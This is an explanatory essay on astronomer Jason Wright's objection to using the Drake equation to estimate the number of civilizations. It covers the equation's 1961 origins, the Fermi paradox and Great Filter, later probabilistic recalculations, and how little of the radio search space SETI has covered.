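# Jason Wright's objection to using the Drake equation to estimate civilizations

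## The 1961 Green Bank meeting and what the equation was for

The Drake equation multiplies seven factors to give N, the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that are detectable at a given time. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961, and scientists have been using it to estimate N ever since. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State who works on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, objects to that use. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), a guide for newcomers to the field, Wright treats the equation as an aid to thinking that was never meant to be solved, and its terms as too uncertain to yield a value of N.

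Part of Wright's objection is historical and concerns what Drake wanted the equation for. Drake gave several accounts of his purpose, and they do not all agree.

### How Drake came to write it

In the spring of 1960, Drake used a radio telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen for signals from two nearby Sun-like stars. This was Project Ozma, the first modern SETI search. It found nothing but drew a lot of press, and in the summer of 1961 J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the National Academy of Sciences, telephoned Drake to propose a meeting. Kellermann (2023), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, lists the three questions the meeting was to consider: under what conditions anyone could observe intelligent radio transmissions, whether it was worth observing with existing equipment or the prospects were too small to be interesting, and what observations would make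 a negative result interesting.

Drake had to draft the programme alone. According to *The Origin of the Drake Equation* (Drake and Sobel 2010), he began by listing what one would need to know to discover life in space. He tried to rank the topics by importance but couldn't, because they all seemed equally important. He then saw that multiplying them together would give the number of communicating civilizations. On November 1, 1961, he wrote the result on a blackboard in front of about a dozen people, including the physicist Philip Morrison, the chemist Melvin Calvin and a young Carl Sagan.

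Similar estimates predate the 1961 meeting. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of research from 2020, traces "Drake-like calculations" back at least to Maunder in 1913.

### The seven factors

The equation is

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first six factors together give the yearly rate at which new detectable civilizations appear in the Galaxy. Multiplying that rate by how long each one stays detectable gives the number detectable at any one time. If one civilization appears per year and each stays detectable for 10,000 years, the number detectable eventually levels off at about 10,000. Each fraction applies only to the cases that passed the step before it, so the factors don't need to be independent for the multiplication to work, though Drake and Sobel call them independent.

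| Factor | Meaning | Value used in 1961 | Basis today |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed in the Galaxy per year | 1 | Measured |
| fp | Fraction of those stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | Measured, close to 1 |
| ne | Planets per such star that could support life | 1 to 5 | Partly measured |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life appears | 1 | Earth alone |
| fi | Fraction of living planets that produce intelligence | 1 | Earth alone |
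| fc | Fraction of those that develop detectable technology | 0.1 to 0.2 | Earth alone |
| L | Average years a civilization stays detectable | 1,000 to 100 million | Earth alone |

In 1961 astronomers had a fair estimate only for R*, and even that depends on which stars they count. Nadia Drake (2014) reports in *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that early estimates were one or two a year for Sun-like stars, and that the figure rises to five to ten when astronomers include small red dwarfs. The estimate of fp has changed most since then. Nobody had detected a planet outside the solar system in 1961, but astronomers now know that practically every star has planets.

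Astronomers have made partial progress on ne. Nadia Drake (2021) reports in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* that NASA's Kepler telescope found rocky planets at a temperate distance from their stars to be common, with perhaps 300 million around Sun-like stars. But a temperate orbit does not make a planet habitable, and the count also changes if it includes moons such as Jupiter's Europa, which has an ocean under its ice.

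Earth is the only known case for estimating fl and the factors after it, but Drake thought it was an informative one. In *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, an interview with his daughter Nadia for *Science News*, he set fl, fi and fc all at 1 because chemists have found many routes to the molecules of life, life appeared on Earth about as early as it could, and the fossil record shows brains growing larger over time. He also argued that our being the only technological species on Earth doesn't imply that such species are rare, since some species has to be first and will always find itself alone.

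That reply is a good one, but anyone able to ask about fl lives on a planet where life arose, whether life arises on every suitable planet or on one in a billion. So the mere fact that life arose here is very weak evidence of how often it arises elsewhere. Life's early start is some evidence for a high fl, but it is a single data point.

### What the numbers gave

The group's lowest values for the first six factors give 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02, or one new detectable civilization every fifty years. The highest give 1 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.5, or one every two years. Multiplying the lower rate by an L of 1,000 years gives an N of 20, and multiplying the higher rate by an L of 100 million years gives an N of 50 million.

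Drake and Sobel report that the group's best estimates for the first six factors multiplied out to roughly 1, because the factors above one more or less cancelled those below it. This leaves N ≈ L, though it rounds up generously from a range that stops at 0.5. Morrison seems to have used a smaller product. Billings (2013) reports in *The 1961 conference where brilliant scientists came together to discuss the search* that Morrison reckoned that if the average civilization lasted only a decade, there would most likely be just one in the Galaxy at a time, which implies a product of about 0.1. These differences are small compared with the spread in L. With the product rounded to 1, N lies anywhere between 1,000 and 100 million.

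Most of the uncertainty came from L. The highest N in the worked range is 2.5 million times the lowest. L contributes a factor of 100,000 to that, and the other six terms together contribute a factor of 25. This is why Otto Struve, the observatory's director, toasted L at the end of the meeting: "To the value of L. May it prove to be a very large number."

The dominance of L is partly an artefact, however. The group entered fl and fi as exactly 1, with no range at all, so neither could add anything to the spread. Let fl be as low as one in a billion and it would swamp L. (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord built their 2018 recalculation on giving such factors honest ranges.)

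Drake guessed in 1961, and again fifty years later, that L was 10,000 years. L is an average, so a few very long-lived civilizations can dominate it. In the *Science News* interview, Drake supposed that 99 percent of civilizations are detectable for 70 years and 1 percent for a billion, which gives a mean of about 10 million years. He called this "strictly correct" and also "intuitively offensive", since the result depends on one outlier that nobody has observed, and said that taking the geometric mean instead gives 10,000 years.

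The geometric mean of those inputs is a little over 80 years, not 10,000. More importantly, the equation requires the arithmetic mean, because N is the number of civilizations actually present, and long-lived ones are present for longer. The values Drake gave for the other factors in that interview (R* = 10, fp = 0.8, ne = 3 and the rest 1) multiply to 24, not 1. With L at 10,000, N would be 240,000, but Drake kept saying 10,000. These discrepancies are acceptable in a back-of-the-envelope figure, but they suggest that 10,000 was a number Drake found plausible rather than one he calculated. Billings suspects the same of the 1961 version, remarking that it was probably no coincidence that Drake's estimate made detection difficult but still within reach.

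L is also easy to misread, because it measures how long a civilization stays detectable, not how long it survives. Earth is becoming harder to detect by radio as cable and low-power transmitters replace strong broadcasts, and Drake expected its detectable period to be short even if nothing bad happens to us. Conversely, Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute pointed out to Nadia Drake that a civilization could build a technosignature (any remotely observable sign of technology, such as a radio signal or waste heat) that outlasts its builders. L also depends on the listener, since a more sensitive telescope detects the same civilization for longer.

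### Agenda or calculation?

Several sources support the view that Drake wrote the equation as an agenda. He and Sobel call it "my agenda formula". Billings writes that Drake intended it only to guide the discussions at Green Bank. In her 2014 article, Nadia Drake says that prediction was never really what her father intended, and she quotes the astrophysicist Sara Seager as saying that this is not an equation one is going to solve.

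But Drake also said more than once that he was trying to estimate a number. He told *Science News* that he wanted to understand what governs how many civilizations there are to detect, "and to see if I could quantify that number." In *Reflections on the Equation* (2013), a preface to a journal issue, he said more bluntly that the goal was to estimate the number of detectable civilizations, which would show serious searchers how hard their task was. A few sentences later he described the equation as a convenient agenda, "seven topics, seven sessions". He evidently saw no conflict between the two purposes. The SETI Institute also accepts both in *The Drake Equation*, saying that the equation originated as an agenda and that its "straightforward intent" was to estimate N.

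These recollections all date from decades later, and people tend to remember events as neater than they were. What the meeting had to decide may be better evidence. Pearman's group wanted to know whether a search's chances of success were too small to justify the effort, and nobody can answer that without at least a rough idea of N. The participants did put in values and multiply them. Drake later used the result to judge how large a search should be. He reasoned that 10,000 civilizations among perhaps 100 billion stars meant one for every 10 million stars, so a realistic search should plan to cover 10 million stars.

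Wright has made a milder version of the historical claim. He told Nadia Drake for her 2021 article that Frank Drake "never intended it to be precise." That is surely right, though Drake still gave an estimate when asked for N in the same article. He said it changed every time he thought about it but was likely between one and a billion, maybe around 10,000.

The equation was both an agenda and a calculation from the first morning. Which of the two Drake intended seems to matter little to whether the equation can produce a good estimate. Anyone who later acquired good values for the seven factors could multiply them even if he had wanted only a list of topics, and bad values would have given him a bad number even if he had wanted only a number. Drake himself said that the answer could be only as good as the factor people knew least about. Wright's case against calculating therefore has to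 rest on the uncertainty of the terms rather than on the equation's history.

### From N to the Great Filter

The size of N matters for more than planning searches. If N is large, the silence needs explaining.

Accounts usually start with a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked his companions, "Where is everybody?" The question later became an argument, most notably in a 1975 paper by Michael Hart. Hart supposed that a civilization sends out ships at a tenth of the speed of light and that its colonies send out more. With no pauses between voyages, they would settle the whole Galaxy in about 650,000 years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so any civilization that started even slightly before ours should have reached us long ago. Hart concluded that there are no others in the Galaxy.

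People now call the apparent conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the absence of any sign of it the "Fermi paradox". There is no real conflict if the expectation is wrong or if we have not looked hard enough. Kellermann repeats the astronomer Martin Rees's caution that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Hart's argument requires only one civilization to leave the place where it began, a possibility that Drake's seven factors do not include. As Wright pointed out to Nadia Drake, the equation assumes that civilizations stay where they began.

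In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that almost nothing gets past at least one step on the path from dead matter to a visible, expanding civilization, since we see so much dead matter and no such civilizations. He called whatever makes the path so rarely completed the Great Filter. An early filter lies before humanity's present stage. Perhaps life almost never begins, or almost never becomes intelligent, which would make Drake's fl or fi tiny. A late filter lies after our present stage and stops civilizations like ours from becoming visible across the Galaxy. If it does so by destroying them, L is short, but a civilization that stayed at home would also fail to complete the path.

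If the filter is early, humanity has already been improbably lucky to get past it, but if it is late, the hard part is still ahead. Hanson concluded that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects probably are.

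## The 2018 recalculation by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord

The Fermi paradox starts from the expectation that N is large. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) trace that expectation to a statistical mistake. People who use the Drake equation usually enter a single best guess (a point estimate) for each factor. They admit that the guesses are uncertain, but multiply them as if they were exact and get a single number for N. That number can be high even when there is a large chance that the Galaxy has no other civilizations.

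Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* illustrates this with a coin flip in which God makes ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

### Nine uncertain factors

The paper's toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilization arises at any given star. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Someone working with point estimates would enter 0.1 for each and get a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 civilizations on average in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that no star produces one would be (1 − 10⁻⁹) multiplied by itself 100 billion times, which is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be a paradox.

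Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the factors together, and repeated this many times. The result was an empty galaxy 21.45 percent of the time.

The average number of civilizations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But a few galaxies with many civilizations, up to about 51,000 each, raise that average, and the median is only about 9. A galaxy can also be empty without any factor being extremely low. If all nine factors are 0.06 instead of 0.1, the expected number drops from 100 to 1.

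So ignoring uncertainty can matter enormously. Whether it does for the real N depends on how uncertain the real factors are, which Sandberg and colleagues estimated in two ways.

### Resampling the published estimates

They first collected dozens of published calculations of N, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Of these, 64 percent put N above 100, which would make an empty Galaxy at least as improbable as in the point-estimate version of the toy example. They then broke the calculations into their factors, picked a published value at random for each factor, multiplied the picks together and repeated this many times. A single product could therefore combine an optimist's value for fl with a pessimist's value for L.

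The resulting N has a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. In 30 percent of the draws, N is below 1, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord treat that share as the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. In 10 percent, N is below 10⁻¹⁰, and they treat that share as the chance that we are alone in the observable universe. N is an expected number, so the chance of an empty Galaxy is strictly about e⁻ᴺ, but they report that using this instead changes the answer by only about 1 percent. The confidence intervals are 27 to 52 percent for the Galaxy and 0.2 to 20 percent for the observable universe.

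The recalculation relies on a range of published guesses rather than measurements, and those guesses could all be wrong in the same direction. But anyone who takes them seriously should also take seriously a chance of roughly one in three that nobody else is in the Galaxy.

### The authors' own ranges

For the other calculation, Sandberg and colleagues chose the ranges themselves. They let R* run from 1 to 100, fp and ne from 0.1 to 1, fi from 0.001 to 1, fc from 0.01 to 1, and L from 100 to 10 billion years. Within each range, they made every order of magnitude equally likely.

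They treated fl differently. They modelled the origin of life as a random event that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time in a suitable chemical mixture. If a planet has a volume V of that mixture for a time t, the expected number of origins is λVt, and the chance of at least one is

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

fl is practically 1 when λVt is well above 1, and about equal to λVt when λVt is far below 1.

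Nobody knows any of the three quantities well. The time might be 10 million years, if life can begin only during a rare geological episode, or 10 billion. The volume might be a deep ocean or a thin film near a source of heat, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put its uncertainty at 20 orders of magnitude or more. The rate is much more uncertain. If life began when many parts happened to fall into the right order, the odds against it grow exponentially with the number of parts. If each part can be any of four kinds and only one sequence works, a sequence of 100 parts is about 10³⁰ times less likely than a sequence of 50.

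Sandberg and colleagues compare the origin of life to protein folding. A moderate-sized protein that moved through its possible shapes at random would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to reach the right one. Real proteins fold quickly, but only because evolution has selected ones that do, and there was no evolution before life. They conclude that λVt is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude.

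Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave λVt a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They say the right centre for the curve is highly unclear, and that they chose a high value to make their own case harder. The result is close to a coin flip between life beginning on almost every suitable planet and on almost none, with only about 2 percent of the probability on values of fl between 1 and 99 percent.

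These ranges give a mean N of 27 million and a median of 0.32. They also give a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

### Counting the silence

Those figures form a prior distribution, which leaves out the fact that we have seen no other civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule to include it. They multiplied the probability of each value of N by the chance of seeing no one if that value were true, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. How much the figures change depends on what we think we have observed.

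| What we have observed | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fl | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing counted yet | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| None using most of the starlight of a galaxy, in about 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
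| None has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

Radio silence hardly affects the estimate, because we have listened to so little of the Galaxy. The survey of galaxies that Wright helped to run has a larger effect, but to use it Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had to assume a 50 percent chance that galaxy-wide civilizations are possible and a 1 percent chance that any given civilization becomes one.

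The absence of settlers matters most, as Hart thought in 1975, but its 99.6 percent figure is also the least secure in the table. It depends on the assumption that civilizations spread and then remain where they settle. The software company Lumina rebuilt the whole model and could not reproduce the paper's settlement result. It also pointed out that the paper's printed formula for the galaxy survey does not contain N, although a more plausible version appears in a supplement.

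The last two columns of the table bear on the Great Filter. Taking the silence into account cuts the median fl by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, while L never falls by much more than half. This difference follows arithmetically from the range of each factor. Silence rules out the combinations of factors that make N large, so at least one factor has to be lower, and a factor that might be anywhere across 200 orders of magnitude can fall much further than L, which spans eight. If all the spreads were bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the factors would share the reduction in proportion to their variances, and the variance of λVt is nearly 500 times that of L.

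The silence is therefore most likely due to an early filter. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct, which matters for the claim that AI is the filter. We might still go extinct soon for reasons unrelated to the silence.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord acknowledge that this conclusion can fail if the early factors are uncertain by less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if fc is radically uncertain. They gave fc a range of only two orders of magnitude, while conceding that no clear argument fixes its value. The seven factors also don't cover whether civilizations ever leave home, and someone deeply unsure about that could attribute the absence of settlers to civilizations staying home instead of to fl.

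### Does the answer just reflect the chosen ranges?

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives only fl a spread of hundreds of orders of magnitude, and it relies on an analogy with protein folding to justify that spread. Early chemistry may have had catalysts that made the first steps far easier than a random search, in which case the analogy would tell us little. Also, because fl cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, widening its range adds many ways for N to be tiny and almost none for it to be large. If a chemist proposed a new route by which life might start, the method could treat it as further uncertainty and lower N, even though an extra route should make life more common.

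The claim about the observable universe depends entirely on fl. If fl is 1 and every other factor is at the bottom of the paper's ranges, N is still 0.00001. N can fall below 10⁻¹⁰ only if fl is under one in 100,000. For anyone confident that life begins on a larger fraction of planets than that, the 38 percent becomes zero.

The claim about the Galaxy holds up better. Lumina's rebuilt model gave a 48 percent chance that we are alone in it, against the paper's 52 percent. The gap probably arises because Lumina read the standard deviation of 50 as natural logarithms, which makes it about 22 orders of magnitude. Lumina thought even this narrower range too extreme and tried milder ones. With fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, fixed at 16 percent, the chance of being alone was 17 percent. With a spread of fl values averaging about 9 percent, it was 23 percent. Even with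 fl set to 1, it was still 10 percent. Giving time, volume and rate separate ranges raised the figure to 84 percent.

The exact figure of 52 percent deserves little weight. It also depends heavily on where Sandberg, Drexler and Ord centred their curve. With the median at one origin per planet, at least half of the probability goes to life being common, so widening the curve could not have pushed the answer far above 50 percent.

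The best reply on behalf of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord is that they don't need their exact figure. They need only the claim that an empty Galaxy should not astonish us, and a 10 percent chance of one is enough for that. To restore the paradox, a critic would have to show that very low values of fl are implausible, not just that the low tail is arbitrary, and nobody yet knows enough about how life begins to do so. Life's early start on Earth is the evidence usually offered, but it supports a high floor for fl mostly for people who began by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That starting assumption gives only a one in a thousand chance that fl is below one in a thousand, before any evidence is considered, so it already assumes most of the conclusion.

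It would be different if we had a second example. Lumina worked out what would follow if astronomers found microbes on another body, such as Saturn's moon Titan. The chance that we are alone in the Galaxy would fall from 48.5 percent to 6.6 percent. (This supposes that the microbes arose separately from life on Earth.)

### A crowded cosmos or an empty one

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, also find that fl is probably close to 0 or close to 1, but they do so without a chemical model. They borrow a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone adds an unknown compound to a long row of beakers of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if the small differences between beakers happened to determine the outcome. Kipping and Lewis think the same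 holds for life on a large set of Earth-like planets, and for technology.

To connect this with Drake, they merge his first six factors into a birth rate and turn L into a death rate. Picture every place that could host a civilization as a seat. Empty seats fill at a rate λB and occupied seats empty at a rate λD. When births balance deaths, the fraction of seats occupied is

F = r / (1 + r), where r = λB / λD

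If r is 15, then 15 of every 16 seats are occupied. If r is one in a million, F is also very nearly one in a million. This fixes a small defect in Drake's version, which can give more civilizations than stars if L is long enough.

Since r could be almost anything, Kipping and Lewis treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. Rearranging the formula for F gives r = F / (1 − F), so the probability density of F is proportional to 1 / [F(1 − F)]. This density, which statisticians call the Haldane prior, rises steeply near F = 0 and F = 1 and is lowest in the middle, so it favours a cosmos that is nearly empty or nearly full.

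For technological life, Kipping and Lewis reject values of F near 1, because we have found no one else and because Earth had no technology for almost all of its history. A SETI survey of 10,000 stars can succeed only if F is well above one in 10,000, so optimists need r to be below 1 but not too far below, which Kipping and Lewis regard as fine-tuning. They don't extend the argument to life in general, since a universe full of microbes would fit everything we have seen.

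"Fine-tuning" seems too strong, or at least it depends on how low r can go, which nobody knows. In a Galaxy with 100 billion seats, any r between 10⁻¹¹ and 1 gives at least one civilization on average, a range of eleven orders of magnitude. If r can go no lower than 10⁻³⁰, that range covers more than a third of the orders of magnitude below 1. If r can go as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰, it covers less than 6 percent. Kipping and Lewis say that there is no sensible lower limit at present, so their argument has the same missing limit as the 2018 paper.

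### What our own existence counts for

In October 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, produced a much larger calculation of this kind, which the business professor Ethan Mollick had commissioned. *Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026) simulated two million universes, drawing each unknown from a wide range, and checked which ones fit the timing of life on Earth, the lack of visible visitors, the lack of any galaxy whose starlight someone is collecting, and 60 years of radio silence. Claude estimated a 73 percent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, with no one on the way from another galaxy. It estimated a 16 percent chance that there are other civilizations but they never spread beyond their home, and an 11 percent chance that some have spread but are still on their way here, or are here unnoticed.

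The model's estimate was 47 percent before counting any evidence. It rose to 73 percent because the evidence eliminated one explanation, that someone has openly settled the Galaxy, which had held 36 percent. Dividing 47 by the remaining 64 gives 73 percent. The assumptions behind other well-known views give results from 13 to 94 percent. Claude also reran the analysis 400 times with randomly varied assumptions and typically got 56 percent, with nine runs in ten falling between 26 and 78. Claude thinks its own assumptions favor an empty Galaxy more than most defensible ones do, so 56 percent may be the fairer summary.

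Claude's result depended most on the assumption about what we can infer from our own existence. The 73 percent figure assumes we can infer nothing from it about how common civilizations are. The figure falls to 54 percent if we reason as though each of us were a person picked at random from all civilizations, and to below 1 percent if we count our existence as evidence that civilizations like ours are numerous.

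If the coin from earlier lands heads, there are about ten billion times as many civilizations in which we might have found ourselves. On the last view, that makes heads about ten billion times as likely as tails before anyone looks at the sky. The high average is then no longer misleading, and the silence needs explaining. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way, and Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion holds only if we don't.

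## Wright's case against calculating, 2018 to the present

In July 2018, the summer "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" appeared, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked the astronomer David Hogg for an opinion on it for a blog post, and Hogg forwarded the question to Wright. Wright called the paper's distributions for N "reasonable" and agreed that they are too wide to exclude an N of zero. But Wright said astronomers had understood this from the start, so the dissolution was "hardly novel". The book *Rare Earth* had already argued that advanced life might be very rare, and Congress had used the same argument to justify blocking nearly all SETI funding for 25 years. Wright thought it "equally valid" to conclude from the paper that N might be very large, "so we should definitely be looking for them!"

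The charge of unoriginality is only partly right. Failing to exclude zero is different from giving an empty Galaxy a probability of a third or a half, and people who know that N might be zero don't always take that into account. Most published estimates put N above 100. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) still described the equation's standard assumption as N being greater than zero and possibly very large.

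Wright is right that N might be very large, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord asked a different question, which was whether the silence should surprise us. Whether to search depends on the cost of a search and its chance of finding something, and their 48 percent chance that the Galaxy contains another civilization seems high enough to justify searching. Someone could accept both Wright's argument and theirs.

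Wright also complained to Gelman about where the field's effort goes. By Wright's count, NASA and the National Science Foundation had spent just over $2.5 million on SETI in total since 1993. With so little money for observing, most of the literature came from people rearranging and recalculating the Drake equation in their spare time, or proposing another solution to the Fermi paradox without any data.

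### A map of the landscape

Wright (2021) made his case more fully in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He presents the equation as a good Fermi problem, a rough estimate that aims only for the right order of magnitude. He thinks the terms are too uncertain to yield N but grants that the equation shows a large N is plausible.

In a blog post from the same period, "Strategies for SETI III: Advice", Wright contrasts the Drake equation with the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, from which physicists derive results. The Drake equation is "more like a schematic map of the landscape", in a passage that the space blog Centauri Dreams quotes. Wright made a similar comparison to Davis (2021), in *The Fermi paradox and Drake equation*, calling both ideas foundational because they came early and are "rather profound", but not in the way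 Newton's laws are. (Another remark in that article, that the equation's "main drawback" is its inability to account for things nobody has thought of, comes from the astrophysicist Kaitlin Rasmussen.)

Wright's comparison with the Schrödinger equation suggests a better argument than Drake's intentions do, though Wright leaves it implicit. The Schrödinger equation relates a system's state now to its state later, so physicists learn something from it that they didn't put in, and they can check the result in a laboratory. The Drake equation is close to being true by definition, so its result contains nothing that wasn't already in the seven inputs.

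That is also true of every other Fermi problem, and those often work. Suppose someone estimates the number of piano tuners in a city by multiplying seven guesses, each typically off by a factor of three. Some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 18. This works because no single guess is wildly wrong. If one of them might be off by a factor of 10⁵⁰, the errors in the other six are too small to offset it.

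Wright can consistently call the equation a good Fermi problem and say that its terms are too uncertain to give N if he means that it is a good exercise. Working through it can show which factors matter and how little we know about some of them, even without producing a value for N.

For Wright, the "central problem" is that all the biological terms rest on a sample of one, which is us. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues add in *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) that we don't know even this case as well as we think. Geologists millions of years from now could see that something had happened to Earth in our time, but not that technology had caused it. An earlier technological species could therefore have existed without leaving a trace we would recognize. We usually suppose that technology has been detectable for between a ten-millionth and a millionth of the history of life on Earth. If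 earlier species had detectable technology for tens of millions of years, the true figure is about a hundredth. Wright and his colleagues offer no evidence that any did, but we can't use Earth's past to rule it out.

These arguments do not rule out a calculation whose ranges reflect the full uncertainty. If fl might lie anywhere across 200 orders of magnitude, a distribution over all of them is a reasonable way to represent that, and Wright accepted the distributions that Sandberg and colleagues produced. Wright has not answered this objection directly, but he could reply that such a calculation mostly reflects the opinions of the people who make it. No data settle the choice of distributions, and Lumina's choices alone changed the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy from 10 percent to 84 percent.

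This reply counts against the exact figure of 52 percent, but not against the weaker claim that an empty Galaxy should not astonish us. Wright also needs some kind of calculation, because the equation can show that a large N is plausible only if we put plausible values into it and multiply them.

### The missing term for spread

Wright points out in the 2021 guide that the Drake equation assumes civilizations stay at home, while the Fermi paradox assumes they spread. People often overlook this when they present the paradox as a conflict between a large N and our failure to find anyone. If civilizations stay at home, it would be no surprise that we haven't found one yet, even if there were 10,000 of them. But N is the wrong number to look at if they spread, because a single civilization could settle the whole Galaxy.

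Wright and colleagues work out how much difference spread could make. They write one version of the equation for planets with detectable life and another for planets with detectable technology:

N(bio) = R* × fp × ne × fl × Lb

N(tech) = R* × fp × ne × fl × ft × Lt

Here ft is the fraction of living planets that develop detectable technology, which replaces Drake's fi × fc, and Lb and Lt are how long life and technology stay detectable. Dividing the second line by the first leaves

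N(tech) / N(bio) = ft × Lt / Lb

Judging by Earth's past, this ratio is tiny. Life has existed here for about 4 billion years. If technology lasts 400 years and arises on one in a thousand planets with life, then planets with life outnumber those with technology by ten billion to one, and astronomers would do better to look for life.

But this result assumes that technology exists only on planets where it evolved, and the Solar System is already an exception. In 2022 it had one planet with detectable life and four with potentially detectable technology, since human probes were transmitting from Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Wright and colleagues estimate that if spreading between stars is common, the Drake equation could underestimate N(tech) by a factor of up to about 10¹⁰, which would cancel the ten-billion-to-one disadvantage. Technology that had spread so far would also have lasted much longer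 than 400 years, which would make detectable technology much more common than detectable life.

They call this plausible rather than likely, and a factor of 10¹⁰ requires a Galaxy practically full of technology. But spread could matter a great deal even if it is rare. If one civilization in a million reached ten billion sites and the rest never spread, the average would still be about 10,000 sites per civilization, because a few outliers would determine it, as they do with L.

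When an equation leaves out a factor, that is usually a reason to repair it rather than abandon it. Several researchers have proposed a term for spread, and Zubrin (2018), in *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, revised the equation to let life move among the stars and continued to calculate with it. Wright could reply, though this is a reconstruction, that the new term is uncertain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. The repaired equation would describe the Galaxy better but make the estimate of N even less precise.

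### How much searching astronomers have done

Wright also doubts that there is a silence to explain. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) calculated how much of the possible radio search astronomers had completed. They picture the search as a haystack with eight dimensions. Three are for position in space, and the others are sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, polarization and how often the signal repeats. To search all of it, astronomers would have to be able to detect any transmitter at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo, anywhere within about 33,000 light years, at any frequency from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, even if it transmitted only once a year.

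The searches that Wright and his colleagues counted had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the search space, or "cosmic haystack". If the haystack were Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, between the volume of a large hot tub and that of a small swimming pool.

Jill Tarter and colleagues had compared the searching done by 2010 to a drinking glass of water from the oceans, using a somewhat different search space. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives their range for the fraction searched as 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on how long a transmitter lasts. Scaled to the oceans, that is between less than a tenth of a millilitre and about 2,100 litres.

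These fractions don't measure the chance that a search would have succeeded by now. The haystack counts empty space the same as the space around nearby stars, and it includes many kinds of signal that nobody may ever send. Its size also depends heavily on its boundaries. The volume grows with the fifth power of the maximum distance, so halving that distance makes the haystack 32 times smaller.

Even a generous choice of boundaries leaves most of the haystack unsearched. The Breakthrough Listen project's survey of 692 stars covered 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the full haystack. If the haystack included only continuous transmitters in the survey's frequency band, that fraction would be roughly 15 million times larger, or about 6 × 10⁻¹². Wright and colleagues also calculated that the survey would probably have missed every one-megawatt transmitter even if such transmitters were spread evenly through space,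 only a light year apart, and broadcasting continuously in every direction.

Sandberg and colleagues agree that we can learn little from radio silence. The two sides differ more over the survey of 100,000 galaxies, which had a larger effect on the 2018 results. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar call the survey's result a weak limit because it excluded only civilizations that use more than 85 percent of a galaxy's starlight, close to the most any civilization could use.

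Weak limits still have some value. Wright and colleagues recall a reviewer who compared an early experiment on solar neutrinos to a man standing on a mountain who reaches for the moon and concludes that it is more than eight feet away. They defend such limits because a search for something new has to begin by excluding the most obvious possibilities.

Limits of this kind also allow a use of the Drake equation to which Wright's objection doesn't apply. Calculating N requires a value for every factor, but if a search shows that N is below some number, the product of the factors must be below it too, even if we know none of them individually. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) proposes using null results in this way to exclude some combinations of values. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) likewise treats the Fermi paradox as something that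 searches can constrain. The constraints from radio are loose because astronomers have searched so little of the haystack, but they will tighten as more of it is searched.

### Why nobody is here

Hart started from the absence of aliens on Earth. Incomplete radio searches can't explain that absence, because observing it doesn't require a radio telescope. *The Grass of the Universe* reports a classification by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that separates the absence of aliens on Earth from their absence in the Solar System and from the lack of detectable traces anywhere in the observable universe. The haystack calculation is relevant only to the last of these.

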